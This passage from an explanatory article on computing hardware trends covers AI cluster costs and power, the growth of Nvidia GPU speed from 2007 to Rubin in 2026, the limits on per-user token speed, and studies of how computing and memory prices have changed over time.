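| LineShine | 42.2 megawatts | 370 million kWh | $30 million |
| Colossus (March 2025) | 300 megawatts | 2.6 billion kWh | $210 million |
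| Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts | 8.3 billion kWh | $660 million |

The hardware costs much more than the electricity. A Cray-1 cost $7.9 million in 1977, or $42 million in 2025 dollars, and El Capitan cost about $600 million. The hardware of Colossus cost $7 billion, enough to pay its electricity bill for more than 30 years. Governments have not tried to match such sums. The American government's deal with AMD for Lux and a second machine is worth $1 billion, while SpaceX plans to invest more than $74 billion in two computing campuses, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

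As with training compute, most of the growth in AI clusters comes from higher spending, which accounts for about 70% of it on a logarithmic scale. Each year, a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much speed as the year before. Growth that depends on spending can stop as soon as investors lose confidence in the returns.

If the trends continued to 2030, the leading cluster would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion plus about $90 billion for the buildings, and draw 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues think the industry could probably supply the chips and the money. They consider power the most likely obstacle, because no existing industrial site uses nearly that much and a new supply of this size needs permits, equipment and local consent. Companies can work around the power limit at any one site by splitting a training run across several, as Google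 DeepMind reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. The sites must then exchange data over long distances, and together they use at least as much electricity.

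## Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

Colossus and most other large AI clusters run on chips from Nvidia, an American company that started out making graphics processors for games. In 2007 Nvidia released the Tesla C870, its first GPU for scientific computing, with a peak speed of about 0.35 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in 2026, has a peak speed of 4,000 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 11,600 times as fast, and higher clock speed accounts for less than a factor of two of the increase.

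### How a GPU works

A core in an ordinary processor uses much of its silicon to run one stream of instructions quickly, with circuits that predict branches, reorder instructions and hold data close by. A GPU uses most of its silicon for arithmetic. Its thousands of small arithmetic units work in groups, and a control circuit sends the same instruction to many units, which apply it to different data at the same time. When a GPU brightens a picture, for example, each unit adds the same amount to a different pixel. While one batch of work waits for memory, the group switches to another. The design is poorly suited to programs with many branches, because when units in a group need different instructions, some sit idle while the others run.

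Most of an AI model's computing time goes into multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. One matrix holds the data, such as an encoded piece of text, and the other holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To get one entry of the result, the chip multiplies a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, pair by pair, and adds up the products. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns gives a million entries and takes about two billion operations. No entry depends on any other, so a million units could work at the same time, all following the same instructions. Each number in the two input matrices is used in 1,000 products, so the chip can fetch it once and reuse it.

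An ordinary arithmetic unit in a GPU does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, which counts as two operations. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that only multiply and add small matrices. A first-generation tensor core multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds a third in a single cycle, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. It does 128 operations per cycle instead of two, so the chip uses less silicon and energy per operation to handle instructions and move intermediate results. Each of Rubin's 896 tensor cores does about 15 times as many 16-bit operations per cycle as a first-generation core.

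### Where the speed came from

The C870 has 128 units that run at 1.35 GHz, according to its specification from Nvidia (2008), so its peak speed is:

128 units × 2 operations × 1.35 billion cycles = 0.35 trillion FLOP/s

Nvidia advertised the chip at "over 500 gigaflops" (0.5 trillion FLOP/s). This figure counts three operations per cycle instead of two, and TechPowerUp attributes the third to separate circuits for special functions. Counting three also gives the 933 billion FLOP/s that Nvidia (2008) lists for the next model, the C1060, which has 240 units at 1.296 GHz. Matrix multiplication can rarely use the third operation, so counting two is fairer. Later specifications also count two, such as the 1.03 trillion FLOP/s that Nvidia (2011) gives for the C2075, which has 448 units at 1.15 GHz.

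Nvidia's 2022 H100 reaches about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). Its tensor cores run at 1.83 GHz, so together they do about 541,000 operations per cycle.

| | C870 (2007) | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 1.35 GHz | 1.83 GHz | about 2.3 GHz (inferred) |
| Operations per cycle | 256 | 541,000 | about 1.7 million |
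| Peak FLOP/s | 0.35 trillion | 990 trillion | 4,000 trillion |
| Number format | 32 bits | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| Gain from the clock since 2007 | | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Gain from operations per cycle | | 2,100 | 6,800 |
| **Total gain** | | **2,900** | **11,600** |

Nvidia's specifications for Rubin do not include a clock speed, but two calculations suggest about 2.3 to 2.4 GHz. The chip has 224 groups of units and does 130 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits on its ordinary units. If each group has 128 ordinary units, as in the H100, the clock would run at about 2.3 GHz. *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, a technical article from valley.town, reports that each group does 32,768 multiply-and-add steps per cycle on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia lists 35,000 trillion FLOP/s for that format, which implies about 2.4 GHz.

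The H100's gain in operations per cycle has two sources. The chip has 16,896 ordinary units, 132 times as many as the C870, and its tensor cores do 16 times as many operations per cycle at 16 bits as those units do at 32:

132 × 16 × 1.36 ≈ 2,900

The last factor is the clock. It accounts for about 4% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

Most of the extra units come from Moore's law. The C870 has 681 million transistors on 484 square millimetres, according to the specification page *NVIDIA Tesla C870 Graphics Card*, and Nvidia counts 336 billion in Rubin. That is 490 times as many, a doubling every 2.1 years. Peak speed has grown even more than the transistor count, rising about 23-fold per transistor because of shorter number formats, circuits specialised for matrix multiplication and the faster clock.

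### Speed, memory, price and power

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted growth rates to 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the C870 to the B300 of 2025, and separately to the fastest chip of each year. They used tensor-core speeds for chips that have tensor cores.

| Quantity | Doubling time, all chips | Doubling time, fastest chip of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
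| 32-bit speed | 1.67 years | 1.5 years |
| 64-bit speed | 2.05 to 3.79 years | 2.0 years |
| Memory capacity | 3.29 years | 2.66 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 years | 2.68 years |
| Price at launch | 5.03 years | 3.39 years |
| Power | 15 years | 8.45 years |

The average for power is low partly because a standard expansion card can draw only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 chips draw between 200 and 300. The power draw of the fastest chips, which have their own sockets and cooling, rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. The price trend is the least certain because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its best chips, large customers negotiate their own, and the trend excludes about a third of the GPUs for lack of data.

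The slow growth at 64 bits reflects Nvidia's choice to favour AI over scientific simulations. Rubin does 33 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits, half the H100's rate. AMD made a different choice, and its best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as the B300 in this format. At 16 bits AMD's chip is only 12% faster, so the rapid growth in AI arithmetic is not limited to Nvidia's designs.

### Why studies disagree about the rate and its causes

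Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 AI chips found that 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years. Using data on over 170 chips, Rahman (2024) found the same doubling time for 16-bit speed, or growth of 36% a year (*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*). Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 62% a year.

The two estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI measures ordinary units and tensor cores separately. It treats the switch to tensor cores at 16 bits as an extra gain, about eightfold on average and 15-fold for the H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that both kinds of circuit share the same silicon, so adding more of one leaves less room for the other. They also think that Epoch AI gives too much weight to chips few people use. Tensor cores seem to explain most of the gap. Doubling every 2.3 years gives roughly 7.8 doublings in 18 years, and an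 eightfold gain adds three more, for a total of 10.8, or one every 1.7 years.

The faster rate better describes what AI developers gained between 2007 and 2025. The slower rate is probably a safer basis for forecasting the next decade, because the introduction of tensor cores was a one-time step, although Nvidia has kept enlarging them.

The fastest GPU of 2019 reached 16 trillion FLOP/s, 46 times the C870's speed, while GPU clock speeds had roughly tripled, which leaves a factor of 15 to explain. An earlier study, *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019), reported both the 16 trillion FLOP/s and the rise in clock speed, from around 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz, yet concluded that frequency was "the most important factor" in the improvement of GPUs. It covered 4,031 processors and GPUs released since 2000, and compared frequency with power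 and chip area but not with the number of arithmetic units.

The tripling may also be partly an artefact of which clock the study used. GPUs of the C870's generation had two, one at 600 MHz for most of the chip and another at 1,350 MHz for the arithmetic units. If the study used the slower clock for the early chips, the clock speed of the arithmetic units rose by only a third.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* tested the candidates on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. The number of cores alone explained 94% of the variation in speed on a logarithmic scale, while transistor size alone explained 51% and clock speed alone 48%. The best model used the number of cores and transistor size, and adding other properties did not improve it enough to justify the extra complexity. This method slightly understates the contribution of clock speed over time, because clock speed can't explain differences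 between GPUs of the same year. Sun and colleagues found that cheap and expensive GPUs released in the same year run at similar frequencies. Comparing the C870 with the H100 avoids this problem and leads to the same conclusion.

### The move to shorter numbers

Since 2022 Nvidia has improved short number formats much faster than long ones:

| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
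| 64-bit FLOP/s | 67 trillion | 33 trillion | 0.5 |
| 32-bit FLOP/s, ordinary units | 66 trillion | 130 trillion | 2.0 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 990 trillion | 4,000 trillion | 4.0 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,980 trillion | 17,500 trillion | 8.8 |
| 4-bit FLOP/s | not available | 35,000 trillion | |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 5.8 |

Halving the bits in each number usually doubles the speed, but on Rubin going from 16 bits to 8 multiplies it by 4.4. Part of the reason is that Rubin's tensor cores take in twice as much of each row and column per cycle as those of Blackwell, the previous generation. A multiplication that took four rounds on Blackwell takes two on Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. At 16 bits, speed has doubled every two years since the H100, which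 is slower than the long-run trend. Rubin also has two pieces of silicon (dies) and the H100 has one, so the 16-bit speed of each die has only doubled in four years.

"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the claim that the speed of Nvidia's chips rose a thousandfold in eight years. It is based on a comparison of 19 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits in 2016 with 20,000 trillion at 4 bits in 2024. The shorter numbers account for a factor of about four. Another factor of two assumes that half of the numbers in a matrix are zeros, which the chip can skip. Nvidia has offered this feature for weights since 2020, but *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that nobody used it, because developers would have had to remove half the weights and retrain their models. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year instead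 of the 138% that Huang's law implies.

Number formats can't shrink much further. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Nvidia's 4-bit format already needs a shared scaling factor for every 16 numbers. Rubin can store weights in about three bits each, using a method that Ibarra and colleagues describe. Each weight is a 3-bit code that selects one of eight values from a small table, and 512 weights share the table. The chip still multiplies the values at 8 bits, so the method saves memory without speeding up the arithmetic.

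Microsoft researchers have trained language models whose weights take only three values, so weights can use fewer than 4 bits. But those models still used 8 bits for the data passing through them. The remaining gain from shorter numbers is at most a factor of four, and probably less.

### Limits on chip size

A chip factory prints circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask, and current machines can expose an area of about 800 square millimetres at a time. Nvidia's largest dies are close to that size. Bigger dies are more likely to contain defects, so Nvidia builds in spare units. A complete H100 die has 18,432 ordinary units, but the chips on sale use at most 16,896 of them.

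Since 2024 Nvidia has got around the limit on die size by joining two dies with a very fast connection, so that they work as one GPU. It planned a version of Rubin with four dies, but according to reports in June 2026 it went back to two because four were too difficult to manufacture (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Joining dies makes each GPU faster, but two dies need about twice the silicon and power of one, so speed per dollar or per watt improves little.

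### Forecasts of a ceiling

Epoch AI used its two-factor model to estimate where GPU speed will stop rising. It assumed that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, a few atoms across at most, and that each core needs at least several hundred thousand transistors. Under these assumptions, speed follows its past trend until transistors stop shrinking, around 2030 in the median case. Speed then grows more slowly, as designers fit more cores into the same number of transistors, and levels off around 2033. The estimated ceiling is 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary units.

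Epoch AI cites three other forecasts. According to the chip industry's 2022 roadmap, circuit features would shrink more slowly and then stop shrinking around 2028. Intel projected in 2022 that chips would reach 10^15 FLOP/s around 2030. Veedrac, a pseudonymous blogger, argued in 2021 that manufacturers could still fit 20 to 100 times as many transistors into the same area. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that power was already levelling off near 300 watts because air and water cooling could not remove more heat.

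| Forecast | Expected limit | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | About 300 watts with the cooling of 2019 | Passed: the B300 draws 1,100 watts |
| Epoch AI | 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s at 32 bits, reached in 2027–2035 | Rubin is at 1.3 × 10^14 |
| Intel | 10^15 FLOP/s around 2030 | Passed at 16 bits; Rubin is at 13% of it at 32 bits |
| Industry roadmap | Shrinking saturates around 2028 | Not yet due |
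| Veedrac | 20 to 100 times the density of 2021 | Rubin has about three times the density of Nvidia's best chip of 2020 |

Only the limit on cooling has clearly not held, because data centres moved to better liquid cooling. Rubin already exceeds the bottom of Epoch AI's range, which rules out a ceiling as low as 10^14, but the rest of the range is still possible.

Even if ordinary 32-bit speed levels off as forecast, that would be weak evidence that AI chips had stopped improving. At 32 bits, the ordinary units on each of Rubin's dies are no faster than those on the H100's single die, because Nvidia used the additional transistors for tensor cores. Rubin's tensor cores reach 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice the top of the forecast range, though with 19-bit numbers instead of full 32-bit ones. Epoch AI's model leaves out tensor cores and the possibility of stacking circuits on top of each other.

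The model's measure of transistor size is also questionable. It uses the names of manufacturing processes, such as "5 nanometres", which no longer match any dimension of a transistor. Epoch AI defends this by showing that the numbers in the names have fallen along with the smallest dimension. But manufacturers choose the names and could keep lowering the numbers after transistors stop shrinking.

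Energy efficiency has a separate limit. The B300 does 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second on 1,100 watts, or about 1.3 × 10^13 per joule. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that silicon chips of the current type could reach at most 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 370 times the B300's efficiency. They based this on the minimum energy for switching transistors, charging wires and leakage. If efficiency improved by 34% a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found for leading AI clusters, chips would take 20 years to reach the limit. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how many transistors must switch for each operation, so the true limit could be several times higher or lower. Still, it suggests that energy efficiency could keep improving for some time after number formats and transistors have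 stopped shrinking.

### Writing speed in a single stream

Parallelism is much less help when an AI model writes one text for one user. A language model produces a token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each token depends on all those before it. To compute the next token, an ordinary model uses every weight once, so the chip must read all the weights from memory. This sets a maximum speed:

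tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

If the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the chip reads 8 terabytes a second, about the bandwidth of a Blackwell chip, it can generate at most 8,000 ÷ 70, or about 114, tokens a second. The maximum is 47 for an H100 and 274 for Rubin. In September 2026, Nvidia quietly lowered Rubin's listed bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*.

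A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights needs about 140 billion operations per token, which Rubin could finish in 8 microseconds at its peak speed. Reading the weights takes 3,600 microseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators avoid most of this idle time by serving many users together, since the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. This greatly raises the total output but doesn't make each user's text appear faster.

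Memory bandwidth has grown mostly through parallelism. The C870 moves 76.8 gigabytes a second over 384 data wires. Rubin moves 250 times as much, and its eight stacks of memory have 16,384 wires, 43 times as many. Each wire carries only about six times as much data per second as in 2007.

Developers have several ways to make a single stream faster:

- Storing the weights in fewer bits means less to read. At the three bits or so that Rubin supports, the same 70 billion weights take up 27 gigabytes, and the maximum rises from 274 tokens a second to about 700.
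- In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a small share of the weights, and the chip can leave the others unread.
- Several chips can each hold part of the model and read their parts at the same time, though they must exchange results many times for every token.
- In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The gain depends on how many guesses are right.

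The cloud company CoreWeave combined such methods in an early test on a rack of 72 Rubin chips, running DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights. Ibarra and colleagues report speeds of up to 350 tokens a second for each user, though they had not verified the results. The best comparable Blackwell system reached 300. Even 150 tokens a second would be about 50% faster than the "fast mode" of leading commercial models in July 2026. Higher speed for each user reduces total output, because fewer users can share each reading of the weights. Raising Rubin's speed from 300 to 350 tokens a second for each user reduced its output per megawatt by 27%.

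Even with unlimited bandwidth, a model would have to pass each token through dozens of layers in order, because each layer needs the result of the one before. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers, five steps per layer and two microseconds of unavoidable delay per step, a token takes at least a millisecond, so the model can't write more than 1,000 tokens a second however many chips it runs on. A faster clock would shorten some of these delays. Without one, Nvidia has concentrated on shortening the gaps between steps. On Rubin, a step can start on the first pieces of data while the previous step is still finishing the rest. Ibarra and colleagues doubt that Rubin has reduced the delay in fetching data from memory at all.

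Amdahl's law also applies within the chip. A language model has to calculate many exponentials between two of its matrix multiplications, and tensor cores can't calculate them. As tensor cores got faster, this step took up a growing share of the time, so Nvidia has quadrupled the speed of 16-bit exponentials since the first Blackwell chips.

These limits matter most for models that reason at length before they answer. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning needs about 15 minutes at 114 tokens a second and almost five minutes at 350. An operator with twice as many chips can answer twice as many questions in that time, but each user waits about as long unless the reasoning can be split into parts that run in parallel.

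## The price of computing and memory, and how much of it exists

Progress in AI depends on the speed of each chip, how much computing a dollar buys, and how many chips exist. Computing has been getting cheaper since the first electronic computers, but at very uneven rates. Published estimates of recent progress differ by a factor of ten or more. Memory prices fell much more slowly after about 2012 and rose sharply in late 2025. Even so, the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown faster than computing per dollar did in any decade on record.

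### Nordhaus's record from 1850 to 2006

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the Yale economist Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 ways of calculating, from pencil and paper to the desktop computers of 2006. He measured the price of computation rather than the price of computers, because a computer bought in 2006 did far more than one bought in 1970. He estimated that the cost of a given amount of computation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion.

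His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. No single test suits both an adding machine and a PC, so he linked several. He used addition time for the oldest machines, formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory size from the Second World War to about 1975, and benchmark programs after that. He then worked out what each machine cost to use:

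cost of computation = (hourly cost of owning the machine + hourly running costs) ÷ computations per hour

Owning a computer costs 10% of its price a year in interest and 10% in depreciation, spread over 2,000 hours of use a year. A hypothetical $2,000 computer therefore costs $400 a year, or 20 cents an hour, before running costs.

Errors could build up in a chain of tests covering a century and a half, so Nordhaus checked the result with simple additions and multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer. In this direct test, the Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion given by his index.

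Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates of decline in price. Converted to ordinary yearly growth in the computing a dollar buys, they are:

| Period | Yearly growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
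| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

The price of computing fell more slowly from 1975 to 1985 than in any other decade after the Second World War, although Intel's clock speeds were rising by almost 30% a year. Nordhaus could not determine exactly when the slowdown began or what caused it. The price fell faster in the following decade than in any other, so a few slow years are weak evidence that the decline is ending.

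Faster clocks contributed a lot to the rapid growth in computing per dollar between the 1980s and the early 2000s. From the typical machine of the 1980s to that of the 1990s, clock speed rose 23-fold and computing per dollar about 2,300-fold. By 2000–2006, they had risen by further factors of 10 and 150. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in clock speed equals about 40% of the first gain in computing per dollar and 46% of the second. Anyone who knew in 2006 that clock speeds had stalled therefore had good reason to expect computing per dollar to grow more slowly too.

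Official American price indexes show a much slower fall, partly because the price of a computer covers more than computation. In late 2005, a Pentium 4 cost $218 and the Dell desktop that contained it cost $809. Disk drives, software, assembly and other parts made up the difference, and Nordhaus thinks their prices fell more slowly than the price of computation.

### Processors from 2000 to 2022

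Coyle and Hampton, two economists at the University of Cambridge, extended the record to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023). They used the prices of processor chips instead of whole computers and measured the chips' speed with four versions of the SPEC tests. Two are "rate" tests, which run many copies of a program at once, and two are "speed" tests, which time a single task.

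| Period | Integer rate test | Integer speed test | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 80% | 29% | 57% |
| 2005–2015 | 29% | 15% | 23% |
| 2015–2022 | 12% | 6% | 3% |

These are yearly growth rates in performance per dollar, converted from Coyle and Hampton's figures. Their paper labels the rates as percentages, but the numbers are changes in base-10 logarithms. The "1.4%" a year it reports for 2015 to 2022 is actually 3.3%, and the "19.5%" for 2000 to 2005 is 57%. Nordhaus used natural logarithms, so comparing the two papers' published rates directly gives the false impression that growth collapsed around 2000.

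Over the 22 years, the performance a dollar could buy rose roughly 530-fold on the integer rate test, but only 22-fold on the speed test. Buyers whose work could run in parallel therefore got most of the improvement in performance per dollar. The true gap may be wider, because the newest speed tests let some programs use several cores.

The average growth of 3% a year after 2015 probably makes the slowdown look worse than it was. Performance per dollar fell by 13% a year on one of the four tests, a speed test that involves a lot of arithmetic on fractions, while growth on the other three averaged about 9%. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar work, along with shortages during the pandemic, may have raised the price of chips that do well on this test. Their sample also consists mostly of server chips, whose prices depend on competition between very few sellers.

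### From tenfold in four years to tenfold in twelve

People who forecast AI have often used the price of computing to estimate when hardware for a human-level system would become affordable. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) gave them a simple figure, a tenfold gain about every four years over the previous quarter of a century. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, based it on four sources:

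- Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier version of his study, found average growth in computer power of 55% a year since 1940. Growth since 1980 was about 80% a year, or tenfold every four years.
- Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found that instructions per second per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years over the long run, and every 3.5 years most recently. FLOP/s per dollar took 7.7 years.
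- Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber found a tenfold gain every four years between 2000 and 2014.
- A list on Wikipedia implied a tenfold gain roughly every four years since the early 1960s.

The agreement is weaker evidence because Nordhaus and the Muehlhauser and Rieber study both rely heavily on data that the roboticist Hans Moravec collected. Only the last two sources have data after 2002, and AI Impacts called the Wikipedia list dubious. Its staff spent half an hour trying to confirm the 2015 entry and failed, and the listed price was less than a tenth of any they could find on sale. The four-year figure is therefore well supported up to about 2000 but weakly supported for the years after clock speeds stalled.

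In 2017 AI Impacts checked whether the trend still held by looking at GPUs, which had become the cheapest source of computing. It used two sets of data. The first, theoretical peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic divided by launch price, had risen by 15 to 26% a year, or tenfold every 10 to 16 years. The second was a list of the best-value GPUs from the benchmark publisher PassMark, which AI Impacts recovered from archived copies of PassMark's website. The cheapest entries appeared and disappeared in ways that suggested errors, so AI Impacts tracked GPUs near the top of the list instead. Their performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, or rose tenfold every 12 years.

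The group acknowledged that the data were bad. Some sources reported "FLOPS" without saying how they were measured. Benchmarks with the same name gave different results at different times, and many products had no clear launch price. Researchers noticed mistakes mainly when a result looked unbelievable, so the remaining mistakes probably favoured results they already expected. Grace (2017), who led the work, explained that older studies could use poor data because they covered a trillion-fold gain, and points that are wrong by a factor of a thousand still show a clear trend over that range. Such points are useless for judging the last five years.

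The measured rate at which computing gets cheaper can depend on the choice of machine, and a trend that starts with one kind of machine and ends with another can show nearly any rate. HumanProgress' *Vastly Cheaper Computation* puts the cost of a billion FLOP/s at $640 in 2000 and $0.03 in late 2017, a tenfold drop almost exactly every four years. In the same year, AI Impacts estimated that the same speed cost about $3 on a leading supercomputer, 100 times as much.

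AI Impacts was probably right that progress had slowed, since Coyle and Hampton also found a slowdown for ordinary processors using different data. But for AI, its 32-bit figures missed the effect of tensor cores, which Asya Bergal of AI Impacts measured in 2019. She found that performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits, every three years at 16 bits, and every 1.8 years at 16 bits with the combined multiply-and-add operations that tensor cores do. The last figure is based on very few chips.

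### Epoch AI's two studies

In 2022 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It merged two existing datasets and removed duplicates, GPUs older than 2006, and some 16-bit speeds that were probably errors. Peak 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The doubling time was 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month and 2.07 years for the 26 models that AI researchers had commonly used.

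Epoch AI was cautious about the doubling time of 2.07 years, because researchers who switch from mid-range to top GPUs will see faster progress than the hardware industry is making. The interval for these 26 GPUs, 1.54 to 3.13 years, also includes the doubling time for GPUs in general. Epoch AI settled on about 2.5 years and considered anything below two or above three years implausible.

Growth slowed during those 15 years, though. Coyle and Hampton fitted the same 470 GPUs with a trend that could change in 2015, instead of a single line. Performance per dollar grew by 39% a year before then, doubling every 2.1 years, and by 21% a year afterwards, doubling every 3.7 years.

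Epoch AI's 2026 study reaches a much higher rate, 49% a year for 2023 to 2025, mainly because it asks a different question. The earlier study counted each GPU model once, whether it sold a thousand units or a million. The new one divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

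The average weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia's H100 and H200 accounted for 71% of spending, and the average dollar bought about as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 at its 2025 price. By the end of 2025, the H100 and H200 accounted for 1% of spending and Nvidia's Blackwell chips for 79%, and the average dollar bought 2.3 times as much performance. Nearly all of the increase came from buyers moving to newer chips. The H100 became only about 25% better value over the three years, because Nvidia lowered its price a little while other prices rose.

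This explains why the series is flat until mid-2024 and then jumps. It also suggests that the rate will drop between generations. In the last quarter of 2025, when most buyers had already moved to Blackwell, the average rose by only 2 or 3%. A longer comparison gives some support to the overall figure. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast, so it offers 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that gain also works out to 49% a year, although it includes the one-time gain from tensor cores.

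Performance here means peak speed adjusted for number format, so real programs can gain less. The study also uses one representative price for most chips and leaves out the cost of servers, buildings and electricity. A buyer whose other costs stay the same will see total cost per operation fall more slowly than these figures imply.

The studies give different doubling times for performance per dollar because they cover different hardware, years and measures of speed:

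| Study | What it covers | Years | Doubling time | Main reason it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Whole computers | 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | Clock speeds still rising fast |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | Mixed lists of computers | about 1990–2015 | 1.2 years | Little good data after 2002 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Best-value GPUs, mostly at 32 bits | 2011–2017 | 3.0 to 4.8 years | No tensor cores |
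| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs at 32 bits | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | Every model counts equally |
| Coyle and Hampton | The same GPUs | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years | Later years only |
| Coyle and Hampton | Ordinary processors | 2015–2022 | 21 years | No GPUs; one test with rising costs |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips on sale, adjusted for bits | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | Follows spending; includes Blackwell |

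The last row is the most relevant to training AI models, but it covers only three years and one change of hardware generation, which is a poor basis for a long forecast. Price improvements have slowed severely for ordinary software running on ordinary processors.

### Memory prices and the shortage

A computer's main memory consists of DRAM chips, which hold each bit as a small electric charge and lose it when the power goes off. Disks and flash drives keep data without power and cost far less per gigabyte. HumanProgress puts storage at about 2 cents a gigabyte in the late 2010s, when a gigabyte of DRAM cost several dollars.

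John McCallum, who compiled much of the processor data that Nordhaus used, also collected memory prices, many of them from old advertisements. In rounded figures and the dollars of the time, a gigabyte of memory cost:

| Year | Price per gigabyte | Average yearly fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1975 | $50 million | |
| 1980 | $6.5 million | about 38% |
| 1990 | $100,000 | 34% |
| 2000 | $1,000 | 37% |
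| 2010 | $20 | 32% |
| 2020 | $3 | 17% |

IBM's first PC, released in 1981, came with 16 kilobytes of user memory. Nordhaus's typical machine had about half a megabyte in the 1970s, a quarter of a megabyte in the 1980s, 64 megabytes in the 1990s and 2 gigabytes in 2000–2006. The dip in the 1980s probably reflects the arrival of small personal computers, since memory kept getting cheaper. A typical new PC now has 16 gigabytes, so capacity has grown about eightfold in the past two decades, compared with 8,000-fold in the two decades before that.

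Most of the fall in DRAM prices after 2010 came by 2012. A gigabyte cost about $5 in 2012 and only 40% less in 2020. Each DRAM cell needs a capacitor that holds enough charge for the chip to read reliably, and capacitors have been much harder to shrink than transistors. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's DRAM, so prices also depend heavily on how much manufacturing capacity they choose to build.

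Memory prices rose steeply in late 2025. Reuters reported in November that Samsung was charging $239 for a 32-gigabyte module that had cost $149 in September. That is about $7.50 a gigabyte, roughly the same as in 2012 after adjusting for inflation. In January 2026 TrendForce, a market research firm in Taiwan, forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 55 to 60% that quarter, and a month later it raised the forecast to 90 to 95%. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. The memory shortage was still holding back purchases of supercomputers in November 2026.

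AI caused much of this shortage. AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Micron says a gigabyte of it takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. When manufacturers switch production lines to it, they make less memory in total, and buyers of phones and PCs compete for what remains.

The shortage shows that hardware can get more expensive, but not that memory has become harder to make. Prices also jumped in 1988 and 2017, then fell once supply caught up with demand, and the same may happen this time. But a new memory factory takes years to build, so the price of a component can rise for long enough to make a two- or three-year forecast wrong. Epoch AI's price series ends in December 2025, so it misses most of the shortage's effect on AI chips.

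### The world's computing capacity from 1986 to 2007

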